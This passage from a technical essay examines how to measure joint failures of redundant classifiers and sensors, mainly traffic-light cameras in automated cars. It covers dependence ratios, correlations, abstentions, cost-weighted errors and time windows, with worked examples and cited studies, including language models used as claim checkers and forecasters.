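This means the dependence ratio is at most c. The bound is one-sided because it limits only how far the joint probability can exceed the product, so failures may coincide less often than the product implies. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp², since there are three pairs. The same bound for ghosts brings the total to 6cp².

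If the target is one safety-critical mistake in a billion hours and c = 1, each subsystem can make about 1.3 mistakes per 100,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that on the order of 100,000 hours of data would be enough, compared with a billion for testing the complete system. If c = 20, the ratio for the two cameras' misses at red lights, the allowed rate falls to 0.29 per 100,000 hours and about 4.5 times as much data is needed.

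That is a modest penalty for dependence, but 100,000 hours of driving are too few to establish c. If each subsystem just meets the rate for c = 1 and the true ratio for a pair is 1,000, there is still a 98% chance that the log contains no joint failure of that pair. The case for a low c therefore rests on engineering arguments.

The main argument for counting hazardous errors separately is that they can be nearly independent even when errors in general are not. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera in fog tends to miss objects, while a lidar may report objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its light. Suppose that 5% of demands occur in fog, where the camera misses an object 10% of the time and the lidar reports a false object 10% of the time, independently of each other, and that neither errs in clear weather. Each is wrong on 0.5% of demands and both are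 wrong on 0.05%, a dependence ratio of 20. But they never make the same kind of error together, so a tester who counted all errors would reject a pair that protects well against misses.

The bound for ghosts can underestimate the risk, however. Suppose that a car could safely keep its lane, move left or slow down gently. One subsystem wrongly rejects keeping the lane and moving left, another rejects moving left and slowing down, and the third rejects slowing down and keeping the lane. Every option then has two votes against it, so the car brakes hard. No subsystem rejects all three actions, so none has a safety-critical ghost by the definition, and the formula would put the risk of this event at zero. The tester therefore has to count, for each action, how often two subsystems wrongly reject it at the same time.

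Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that joint ghosts in heavy fog would do little harm, because the lidar would already have ruled out high speeds and an emergency stop from low speed isn't dangerous. If so, one channel's errors affect how severe the next joint failure can be, which a test on recorded images would not show.

### Errors with different costs

Marking errors as hazardous or benign gives the benign ones a weight of zero. Another approach gives each kind of error a cost. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, studies classifiers that either raise an alarm or stay silent. If γ is the share of demands that call for an alarm, the expected loss per demand is

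cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × (1 − γ) + cost of a miss × miss rate × γ

In Salako's examples, a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.3. With these values, a classifier that only misses, on 0.6% of demands, has the same expected loss (0.006) as one that only raises false alarms, on 2% of demands. The first is right more often (99.4% against 98%), but each of its errors has the larger loss. Salako proves that among all classifiers with the same expected loss, the most reliable is the one whose failures all have the largest loss.

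For two redundant classifiers, there are four possible pairs of outputs, and the adjudicator can respond to each pair with an alarm or with silence. That makes 16 possible adjudicators. To find the one with the lowest expected loss, Salako compares the cost of the two responses for each pair of outputs. In two scenarios with randomly generated probabilities, the better response to two alarms differs:

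| | Both raise an alarm, rightly | Both raise an alarm, wrongly | Cost of sounding the alarm | Cost of staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0.8% of demands | 11.2% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| Scenario 2 | 7.4% | 22.6% | 0.068 | 0.074 |

With these costs, sounding the alarm when both classifiers raise one is worthwhile only if more than 0.3 / 1.3 = 23% of joint alarms are right. The share is 7% in scenario 1 and 25% in scenario 2, so the adjudicator should suppress joint alarms in scenario 1 but not in scenario 2. Real classifiers would rarely be as bad as those in scenario 1, but the calculation shows that choosing an adjudicator also requires separate tables of joint outputs for demands that call for action and demands that don't.

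The adjudicator with the lowest expected loss may be wrong very often. Salako found that where misses are rare and cause far greater loss than false alarms, the most reliable classifier with the same expected loss can be over a hundred times as accurate. The extra errors are false alarms, each assigned a small loss. They are acceptable only if that loss covers all their consequences, including operators who start ignoring alarms.

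Salako's model assigns every miss the same average severity, but joint misses may be more or less severe than that. If the vehicles that both cameras miss are mostly distant, there is time to recover, and the average overstates the harm from joint misses. If they are mostly nearby vehicles emerging from behind a lorry, the average understates it.

In practice, the designer has to estimate these tables from limited data. Chan, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Assessment of Bayes-“sub”optimal Binary Machine Learning Classifier Risk*, examine how far combined classifiers fall short of the lowest possible expected cost as a result, using pneumonia diagnosis and concrete defect detection as test cases. Uncertainty from the training and validation samples and the relative cost of the two errors together limited how well the combinations worked and how much confidence one could have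 in them. The combinations they call "smoothed" consistently had the lowest risk and the tightest confidence bounds, especially when one error cost far more than the other.

In Scenario 2, both classifiers would raise an alarm on about 300 of 1,000 validation cases. The true share of right alarms among them is 25%, just above the 23% threshold, but the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. With a sample this small, the estimate would fall below the threshold in about one validation in four, and the designer would wrongly choose silence. This mistake raises the expected loss by only 3%, because the two responses have similar expected losses in these cases. But it nearly doubles the share of demands with a miss, from 8.7% to 16.1%. A designer who cares mostly about misses would not consider that a small mistake, which suggests that the assumed cost ratio of 1 to 0.3 was wrong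 for that designer.

### False claims that two models accept

In their work on language models that check claims, Gorbett and colleagues count a shared error only when both models accept a false claim, and they divide the total by the number of false claims. This definition is one-sided because it leaves out errors where both models reject a true claim. It suits a system that lets a claim through when two checkers accept it.

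They compared verdicts taken from the models' text outputs, specifically the probability of the answer "Yes", with those of probes, the simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The results for one kind of probe, averaged over pairs of models and datasets, were:

| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept a false claim | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
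| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Probes reduced the joint rate by about a third, although their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs. Nearly all of the reduction came from individual readers making fewer mistakes. The joint rate was about 1.4 times the rate expected under independence for text outputs and 1.7 times for probes, so by that measure dependence increased even though safety improved.

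The joint rate measures how many false claims get past both checkers, while the correlation measures how closely the checkers' mistakes go together, which indicates whether a more independent partner might help. A designer who picked the pair with the lower correlation would have chosen the text outputs and let through nearly 50% more false claims.

The comparison is limited because Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on labelled examples, while the text outputs were produced without them. The gain also varied by dataset. Probes reduced the joint rate from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but made no difference on a set of simple factual statements.

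A checker that rejects everything scores perfectly on a one-sided count, because it never accepts a false claim. The joint rate for text outputs was 30.2% before Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes. It fell to 13.3% when they made the outputs accept claims only as often as the probes did, with no change to the models. A joint rate for hazardous errors therefore means little without the corresponding rate at which the system rejects true claims.

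Someone who sees only the accepted claims may want to know what share of them is false. On three of the datasets, after the same adjustment, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models' text outputs both accepted were false. These test sets contained equal numbers of true and false claims. The same pair of models would produce a much lower share where most claims are true.

### When hazardous errors are rare

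Counting only hazardous errors often leaves very few events. The two traffic-light cameras made 200 joint errors of any kind on 10,000 lights, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 2.3% for the joint error rate. They both missed 8 of 4,000 red lights, which gives an interval of 0.09% to 0.39% for the hazardous rate. The second interval is much wider relative to its rate because it is based on only 8 events, a small number that the total error count hides. Removing the green lights from the denominator doesn't cause this, since a green light can't contain such a miss.

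Standard formulas can fail at such low numbers. Salay and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the observed error rate m from N test cases, which for 99% confidence is

2.58 × √(m(1 − m) / N)

If the test contains no hazardous errors, m and the margin are both zero, so the formula gives an upper limit of zero. An exact calculation for 1,000 demands without a hazardous error gives an upper limit of about 0.46% at 99% confidence.

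Testing more under difficult conditions can give a more precise estimate of how often both classifiers fail together. Salay and colleagues split the error rate by conditions such as weather and lighting, and weight each part by how often the condition occurs. Suppose that 2% of red lights occur in fog, where both cameras miss 9% of them, and that both miss only 0.02% of the rest. In a random sample of 4,000 red lights, a tester would expect 8 joint misses. If the tester instead records 2,000 red lights in fog and 2,000 in clear weather, the expected number of joint misses rises to about 180, and the standard error of the overall rate falls by about half. This method works only if the tester knows which conditions matter and how common they are.

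The alternative is to use all errors as a stand-in for hazardous ones. There is a reasonable case for this, since benign and hazardous errors come from the same networks and lenses, often in the same weather, and benign ones are much more common. Two detectors that both miss a distant car in the rain may well both miss a nearby one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a beta-binomial model for dependent sensor errors that could serve this purpose. In it, some demands are harder than others, and the channels err independently at any given difficulty. A tester could measure the correlation ρ on all errors and the error rate p on hazardous errors alone, then put both into the approximation Gottschalk and colleagues derive, ρp + p².

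Each camera misses 1% of red lights, and the correlation between the cameras across all errors is 0.23. If that correlation also holds for missed red lights, both cameras would miss the same red light 0.24% of the time, close to the observed 0.2%. Using the dependence ratio for all errors, which is 4, would instead give a joint miss rate of only 0.04%, a fifth of the observed rate. Dependence ratios tend to be higher for rarer errors, so a ratio from common errors can badly understate the risk from rare ones.

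No choice of figure helps if the channels share benign and hazardous errors to different degrees. Suppose each of two cameras errs at 500 of 10,000 red lights, reporting amber (a benign error) at 400 and green or "no light" (a hazardous error) at 100. Both cameras err at the same 100 lights, and at each of these their errors are either both benign or both hazardous.

| Both report amber | Both miss the red light | Share of camera A's misses that camera B shares | Correlation of all errors |
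|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.16 |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 0.16 |

The approximation predicts about 17 joint misses in every row, which is nearly right for the middle row. In the top row, the 1oo2 car never runs a red light. In the bottom row, it runs as many as it would with one camera.

Either extreme could occur in practice. Two cameras with the same colour settings might confuse red and amber at the same lights but miss lights for separate reasons, such as dirt on one lens. Low sun behind a signal might blind both cameras at once, while how each was tuned determines when it confuses red and amber.

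A tester can check the stand-in without waiting for many joint failures. The joint miss rate equals camera A's miss rate multiplied by the share of A's misses that B also makes, so the tester only needs to collect A's misses and see what B reported each time. For the original pair of cameras, the stand-in predicts that B shares about 24% of A's misses. In the test, B shared 8 of A's 40 misses, or 20%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 36%, which is consistent with the prediction. If B had shared 30 of the 40, those few events would have been enough to reject the stand-in.

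## Scores, thresholds and abstentions

A network that detects red lights computes a score, such as a probability of 0.45 that the light is red. The car's software compares this score with a threshold to decide whether to treat the camera's output as a signal to brake. If the light is red, a score of 0.45 is a miss with a threshold of 0.5 and a correct detection with a threshold of 0.4. Similarly, an estimated distance can be counted as wrong only after someone has decided how many metres of error are acceptable. Every count of joint failures therefore depends on the thresholds as well as the models.

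### Two scores with a correlation of 0.5

Suppose that at red lights each camera's score follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. A camera misses the light when its score falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes misses rarer, at the price of more false calls at green lights:

| Miss rate of each camera | Both miss | Dependence ratio | Error correlation | Share of A's misses that B shares |
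|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1.3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 13 | 0.12 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.0054% | 54 | 0.05 | 5% |

The cameras are the same in every row, yet the dependence ratio rises while the error correlation falls. Between the 10% and 1% rows, each camera's miss rate falls by a factor of 10 and the joint rate by a factor of 25. The dependence ratio divides the joint rate by the product of the miss rates, which is the joint rate expected under independence. That product falls by a factor of 100, so the ratio rises. The error correlation divides the excess joint rate by roughly a single miss rate, which shrinks more slowly than the excess, so the correlation falls.

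This matters to a tester who sets a strict threshold to collect enough failures and then applies the result to the threshold used on the road. A tester who applied the 10% row's error correlation of 0.25 to the 1% row would predict a joint miss rate of 0.26%, twice the true value, while one who applied the 10% row's ratio of 3.2 would predict 0.03%, a quarter of the true value.

The correlation between scores doesn't change with the threshold. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this property to model the errors of language models. It assigns each model a hidden, normally distributed score and its own threshold. The threshold sets the model's error rate, and the correlations between the hidden scores separately describe the dependence between models' errors.

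### Estimating the score correlation from right and wrong answers

Many test logs record only whether each channel was right. The tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, estimates the score correlation from such a log. It assumes that the four combinations of right and wrong come from two normal scores, each cut at a threshold. The two error rates fix the thresholds, and the number of joint failures then fixes the correlation. The method gives 0.5 for every row of the table above.

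The original cameras misread 10% and 5% of lights and were both wrong on 2%. The tetrachoric correlation for these errors is about 0.51, while the error correlation is 0.23. For their misses at red lights, 1% each and 0.2% jointly, the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.62. The two tetrachoric correlations are fairly close, even though the dependence ratios, 4 and 20, are very different. The eight joint misses at red lights are compatible with a tetrachoric correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

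Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue against ever using the error correlation (the phi coefficient in statistics) to measure dependence, because it is often small when dependence is strong. For example, in the 1892–93 smallpox epidemic in Leicester, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The phi coefficient between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.61.

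Pohle and colleagues favour two other measures. Cole's coefficient divides the excess joint probability by the largest excess that the two error rates allow, and Yule's Q compares the products of the table's diagonals. Both still change with the threshold. When both channels have the same error rate, Cole's coefficient equals the error correlation, so it falls from 0.25 to 0.12 between the 10% and 1% rows, while Yule's Q rises from 0.71 to 0.89. A tester can recover the correct joint rate from any of these measures by combining it with the error rates from the same test, but the result can be wrong if the measure comes from a different threshold.

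The tetrachoric correlation stays the same when the thresholds change only if the scores have a joint normal distribution, and a tester can't check that from a log of right and wrong answers. According to *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (2024), which covers the general version for any number of ordered categories, the model has one parameter for the correlation and one for each threshold. Two yes-or-no variables therefore need three parameters, and their four-cell table has only three independent proportions, so the model can fit nearly any such table perfectly. If the tester instead logs each score as low, medium or high, the table has eight independent proportions and the model has five parameters, so the tester can check the fit to some extent.

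Extrapolating from a tetrachoric correlation can underestimate coincident failure when a rare cause defeats both channels. Suppose that glare blinds both cameras at one red light in a thousand, and that their scores are otherwise normal with a correlation of 0.5. If each camera misses 10% of red lights, both would miss about 330 of 10,000, compared with 324 without the glare. A test of that size could not distinguish the two cases, and the tetrachoric correlation would still be about 0.51. Extrapolating from that correlation to a miss rate of 0.2% per camera gives a joint miss rate of 0.015%. The true rate is about 0.105%, seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from glare.

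The error can grow with more channels, and Chen found that models fitted to pairs of channels underpredict how often all the channels fail. Using the wrong correlation makes the underprediction much worse. On MATH-500, the average error correlation between models was 0.53, and the average tetrachoric correlation was 0.78. When Chen put 0.53 into a formula that requires the score correlation, the predicted all-wrong rate fell from 2.1% to 0.16%.

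### Errors that have a size and a direction

Some channels report a quantity, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. Suppose that two sensors have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre and no bias, and that the tolerance is 1.64 metres either way, so each sensor is outside it on 10% of demands. The following table compares three correlations between their errors:

| Correlation between the errors in metres | Both outside tolerance | Both report a distance that is too long | Average of the two outside tolerance |
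|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.45% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 1% | 0.25% | 2% |
| −0.5 | 2.45% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

The top and bottom rows look the same in a log that records only "within tolerance" or "outside tolerance". But the sensors almost always err in the same direction in the top row and in opposite directions in the bottom row. If the hazard is overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead, joint failures are about 200 times as common in the top row as in the bottom row.

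Correlating the reported distances instead of the errors would not help, because two working sensors both report long distances when the vehicle is far away. Scores for red have the same problem. If two cameras' scores average +2 at red lights and −2 at green ones, with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the scores correlate at 0.8 over an equal mix of red and green lights. To describe misses, the correlation must be computed from red lights alone.

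### Three language models and 568 forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlation between the signed errors of three older language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The signed error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a forecast of 90% for an event that didn't happen has an error of +0.9.

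The errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, an average of 0.77. The models may have seen some answers in training, but leaving out the questions where this was likely raised the average slightly, to 0.78. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Converting the forecasts to yes or no at a 50% threshold would hide most of this, because forecasts of 55% and 95% for an event that didn't happen would both count as wrong.

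The 0.77 doesn't mean that the models reason alike to that degree, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) gives a formula for forecasts that are independent of each other and of the outcome. Their errors still have the correlation

ρ = variance of the outcome / (variance of the outcome + variance of the forecasts)

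The outcome of a fair coin flip has a variance of 0.25. If two forecasters give unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors correlate at 0.8. Even perfect forecasters, who both answer 50% every time, would have identical errors.

The accuracy figures allow a rough correction for unpredictable outcomes. The Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts, was 0.161 to 0.183 for the models and 0.084 for the Metaculus community. If 0.084 is error that nobody could have avoided, it alone would make the models' errors correlate at about 0.5. The rest of the 0.77 correlation would come from avoidable mistakes that the models share. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research. Human errors on the same 568 questions would be a better comparison.

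### Averaging scores or counting votes

An adjudicator can also average the channels' numbers before it applies a threshold. For n channels whose errors have the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

As n grows, the variance of the average error approaches ρσ², so adding channels never removes the shared part. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which concerns rough numerical estimates, expresses this limit through an effective number of independent estimators, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). By this formula, Spiro's three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The published biases and correlations imply that the average of their forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.150, slightly better than the best model's 0.161. With independent errors and the same biases, the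 score would have been about 0.066.

Averaging repeated runs of one forecaster reduces error even less. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that the mean of ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool had a Brier score only 6.6% lower than a single run. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93 between the runs' errors. However, averaging cut the squared inconsistency between forecasts for a statement and for its negation by 76%, presumably because most of the inconsistency came from random variation between runs.

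How often a vote fails depends only on how often channels fall on the wrong side of the threshold together. How often an average fails also depends on the size and direction of each error, so counts of joint failures don't predict it. Suppose three cameras at a red light give scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 for red, and the threshold is 0.5. Two of the three scores are above the threshold, so a car that uses a vote brakes. The average is 0.42, so a car that averages the scores drives on because of one badly mistaken camera. With scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, the vote misses the light, but the average of 0.62 detects it.

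Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, compared the two approaches on 10,000 handwritten digits. They combined two small networks that were each right on about 99.5% of the digits:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a label only if both networks report it | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| Add the networks' scores and take the highest total | 99.63% | 0.37% | 0% |

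When both networks rank the same digit first, adding their scores can't change the result, so all of the difference comes from the 46 digits on which they disagreed. Adding the scores gave the right answer for 30 of these and the wrong answer for 16. That works well for sorting post, but it is a poor choice for a system that can use a safe fallback when the networks disagree.

### When a channel may answer "I don't know"

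A single channel can also produce the undecided outcome by abstaining when its confidence is too low. In *Optimal Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant IDK Cascades for Real-Time Classification*, Baruah, Bate and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that output "I don't know" (IDK) below a confidence threshold. They count a fault only when a classifier names the wrong class. An abstention is therefore neither a success nor a fault, so a pair of channels has nine possible joint outcomes instead of four.

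Suppose that the two traffic-light cameras may abstain, and that a test covers 4,000 red lights:

| | B reports red | B misses | B abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A reports red** | 3,700 | 10 | 90 | 3,800 |
| **A misses** | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| **A abstains** | 88 | 6 | 86 | 180 |
| **Total** | 3,800 | 20 | 180 | 4,000 |

Both cameras abstain at 86 lights, which is joint abstention. At 10 lights, one abstains while the other misses, which is abstention paired with error. How many red lights the car runs depends on what its adjudicator does with an abstention, assuming that any report of red makes it brake:

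| Treatment of an abstention | Red lights run |
|---|---|
| As a call for braking | 4 |
| Ignored if the other camera answers, and a call for braking if both abstain | 14 |
| As "no red light" | 100 |

Counting abstentions as failures, along with misses, raises the failure rate in the same log from 0.1% to 2.5% and lowers the dependence ratio from 40 to 10. If the tester instead drops every light at which a camera abstained, the ratio is about 67.

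An abstention paired with an error is therefore safe only if one abstention is enough to trigger the fallback. If the adjudicator instead lets the remaining camera decide, nothing protects the car from that camera's error. But braking at every abstention would disrupt traffic. In the example, at least one camera abstains at 274 of the red lights (7%). If the cameras abstained as often at green lights, the car would brake needlessly at about one in fifteen of them.

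Joint abstention is safe if the system can do without an answer. Baruah and colleagues distinguish fail-safe functions, which may stop after a failure, from fail-operational ones, which must keep working. A car that can pull over may be able to tolerate two cameras abstaining at once. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, point out that an aircraft can't simply stop. They accept that a classifier may occasionally reject traffic signs and signals, provided the car still recognises them early enough to brake.

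### Confidence thresholds in practice

Khokhar and colleagues tested classifiers that reject their own doubtful outputs, in the simplest case whenever the most likely class has a probability below 80%. On a set of network attacks, this threshold made a logistic regression reject 62% of inputs and reduced its wrong outputs from 24.5% to 1.7%. A decision tree on the same data always reported a probability of 1, so it rejected nothing and stayed wrong on 12.3%. Two channels with the same threshold can therefore abstain at very different rates.

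To compare classifiers, Khokhar and colleagues measured the double fault, where both are wrong, and the double reject, where both abstain. For two image networks, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3, both with the 80% threshold, the averages over three sets of images were:

| | DenseNet121 | InceptionV3 | Both | Dependence ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.1% | 6.5% | 4% | 12 | 0.68 |
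| Rejected | 32.7% | 27.9% | 23% | 2.5 | 0.66 |

The correlations are nearly equal, and the ratios differ mainly because rejections are much more common than errors. The threshold removed many doubtful answers, but about four fifths of the confident errors DenseNet still made were also errors by InceptionV3, which is more worrying for a designer. Khokhar and colleagues had deliberately altered many of the test images, and pooling three datasets can itself raise the dependence, so these figures describe a hard test more than ordinary use.

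Neither measure counts the images that one network rejects and the other gets wrong. From the rounded figures, these make up at most about 4% of images and could be as common as double faults. Assessing an adjudicator that relies on whichever network answers would require that number.

Baruah and colleagues describe a system that runs classifiers one after another until enough of them have named a class. To tolerate one fault, it needs matching answers from two classifiers that are unlikely to fail together. If the answers differ, or too few classifiers answer, a fallback classifier decides. In an invented example with four classifiers, all four abstain on only 5% of inputs, but the fallback runs on 50%, because on many inputs only one classifier answers, or the two that answer are not allowed to check each other.

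Designers exclude such pairs if they share a possible cause of failure, such as a sensor, or if test data show that their errors are correlated. A fixed limit on the error correlation would be a weak safeguard. For the two normal scores from the start of this section, the error correlation would exceed a limit of 0.2 at a 10% error rate but not at 1%.

The scheme also assumes that the fallback classifier makes no mistakes. But it receives the inputs that the others found hard, so its average error rate is a poor predictor of how it will do on them. Suppose a backup camera system takes over at the 86 red lights where both cameras abstained, and would miss 1% of all 4,000 red lights, or 40. If all 40 are among the 86, it misses nearly half of the lights for which the car depends on it.

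## Choosing the demand and the time window

Two channels usually count as failing together when both are wrong "on the same input". For a camera that delivers ten images a second, "the same input" could mean one image, one object that appears in many images, or one approach to a junction.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, use the narrowest time window. In their model of flight software, which typically runs 10 to 100 cycles per second, versions have a coincident error only if they are wrong in the same cycle. Errors one cycle apart do not count, although the aircraft's heading hardly changes in that time. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a much wider window. It counts a car's perception and its driving software as failing simultaneously if both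 mishandle the same instance of a hazardous situation, which may last several seconds.

### Frames, objects, encounters and hours

Suppose a car drives for 500 hours, meets 1,000 stopped vehicles and records 30 frames (single images) of each at ten frames per second. Each of its two cameras misses 20 of the vehicles in every frame, including 4 that both cameras miss. No hour contains more than one missed vehicle.

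| Unit | Number in the test | Each camera fails | Both fail | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 500 | 4% | 0.8% | 5 |
| Encounter | 1,000 | 2% | 0.4% | 10 |
| Frame with a stopped vehicle | 30,000 | 2% | 0.4% | 10 |
| Any frame | 18,000,000 | 0.0033% | 0.00067% | 6,000 |

The rows for encounters and for frames with a vehicle agree only because every encounter has the same length and every miss lasts for the whole encounter. In real traffic, frame counts give the most weight to the longest encounters. A car that waits for a minute behind a stopped vehicle records 600 frames of it, as many as in 20 of the encounters above. Nearly all of those frames are easy because the vehicle is close.

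Counting by object removes this weighting, but one decision may concern several objects. If two pedestrians cross side by side and both cameras miss the one on the left but see the one on the right, the count by object includes a joint miss, even though the car brakes for both people. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores errors frame by frame and then combines the scores for each tracked object. One of its measures adds up the speed a car would lose because of a persistent phantom object. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error.

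The number of coincident failures per hour depends on where the car drives. If both cameras miss the same 0.2% of red lights, the car will run 0.04 red lights per hour in a city where it meets 20 an hour, but 0.0004 per hour on a route where it meets one every five hours, even though the cameras are equally good on both routes.

### Acting on demand and acting continuously

Functional safety standards make a related distinction based on how often demands occur. According to Electropedia's *mode of operation (SIL)*, a safety system works in low demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as its periodic tests. If demands come more often, it works in high demand or continuous mode. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives anti-lock brakes as an example of a function that responds to demands, and fly-by-wire control of an aircraft as one that works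 continuously.

A car meets red lights far more than once a year, so the frequency limit would put braking for them in the second group. But the car still has to respond to separate events, and for measuring joint failures that matters more than their frequency. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* draws the line this way. In its discrete mode, the system faces short-lived situations, such as a slower vehicle cutting in. In its continuous mode, the system handles a situation for some time and can fail at any moment, as when it follows a truck. The two modes use different figures to reach a rate of hazardous behaviour per hour of driving:

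discrete: situations per hour × probability of failure per situation

continuous: share of driving time × failures per hour in the situation

In BMW's example, the car encounters a vehicle stopped between two lanes once every 50 hours, so the limit of 5 failures in 10 million encounters allows one failure in 100 million hours of driving. For estimating lane position, a continuous task, BMW counts failures per hour instead. It adds one to the number of failures observed and divides by the hours driven, so 2,000 hours without a failure give an estimate of one failure in 2,000 hours.

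Braking for a red light or a stopped vehicle therefore calls for a count by encounter, and keeping to the lane calls for a count by hour. Joint failures per hour need one more choice, because two failures rarely begin at exactly the same moment. If two lane estimators drop out independently, λ₁ and λ₂ times per hour, the expected number of times per hour that they do so within w hours of each other is

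2wλ₁λ₂

Suppose two redundant channels each drop out once in ten hours. Chance alone produces a joint failure about once in 180,000 hours with a one-second window, and about once in 3,000 hours with a one-minute window. Readers therefore can't interpret a dependence ratio for a continuous function unless the tester states the window.

### Thirty frames and a filter

Encounters need a time window too, because channels seldom act on a single frame. BMW's sensor channels use debouncing, which filters out rapid changes in the readings so that a brief false detection doesn't make the car brake. Debouncing also delays true detections.

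Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, which comes into view 53 metres away. The car covers 1.5 metres per frame, so an encounter of 30 frames lasts three seconds. Each channel reports the vehicle only after detecting it in 15 consecutive frames. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs 23.6 metres to stop. The vehicle is 24.5 metres away at frame 20 and 23 metres away at frame 21, so a channel must report by frame 20.

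Channel A misses frames 1 to 12. It detects the vehicle from frame 13 and reports it at frame 27, which is too late. Channel B detects the vehicle in frames 1 to 12, three short of the required 15 in a row, and then misses frames 13 to 24. Only six frames remain, so it never reports. The channels never miss the same frame, yet both fail on the demand, and a car that uses them in a 1oo2 arrangement hits the vehicle.

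In this encounter, each channel misses 40% of frames. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss about five of the 30 frames. They never miss the same frame, so the error correlation by frame is −0.67 and the channels seem to complement each other very well. If ten of 1,000 encounters follow this pattern and the rest contain no misses, the dependence ratio is 0 by frame and 100 by encounter, which are the lowest and highest values possible at these error rates.

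The reverse can also happen. Suppose that both channels miss only frame 10. With the strict filter, each restarts its count at frame 11 and reports at frame 25, again too late. A miss anywhere from frame 6 to frame 15 also makes the report too late, because every run of 15 frames that ends by frame 20 includes all of those frames. If the filter instead bridges short gaps, so that one missed frame pauses the count without resetting it, both channels report at frame 16, in time to stop. If both channels miss frame 10 in 100 of the 1,000 encounters and nothing else goes wrong, no demand fails with the bridging filter, even though the channels miss exactly the same frames and the dependence ratio by frame is 300.

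The result also depends on where the system combines the channels. It can filter each channel first and brake if either one reports the vehicle, or it can merge the detections frame by frame and filter the merged stream:

| Missed frames | Filter | Channel A reports | Channel B reports | Merged stream reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misses 1–12, B misses 13–24 | Strict | Frame 27 (late) | Never | Frame 15 |
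| Both miss 10 | Strict | Frame 25 (late) | Frame 25 (late) | Frame 25 (late) |
| Both miss 10 | Bridges one frame | Frame 16 | Frame 16 | Frame 16 |

In the first row, at least one channel detects the vehicle in every frame, so the merged stream reports it at frame 15 and the car stops. For a system that merges the channels before filtering, the count of frames that both channels miss is the right starting point, but the tester still has to apply the filter. For a system that filters first, the tester has to compare the channels' filtered reports.

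Merging first increases false alarms. If channel A detects a phantom object in frames 1 to 8 and channel B detects one in the same place in frames 9 to 15, the merged stream would report it even though neither channel would alone.

### Detection distance

The deadline at frame 20 is a strict pass mark, and channel A's late report is still worth something. At frame 27 the vehicle is 14 metres away. The car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 6.5 metres, and it hits the vehicle at

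√(15² − 2 × 7 × 6.5) ≈ 11.6 m/s

Without any report, it would have hit the vehicle at 15 m/s.

For this reason, BMW describes each channel by its detection distance, the distance at which it has located the vehicle accurately enough. BMW does not reduce this to pass or fail, because a slightly late detection would then count as a total failure even if it prevented most of the harm. Each channel calls for braking at its detection distance or at the distance the car needs to stop, whichever is shorter. In BMW's 2oo3 design, braking begins with the second call, which comes at the middle of the three distances. In a 1oo2 design, braking would begin at the longer of the two distances, and in a 2oo2 design at the shorter.

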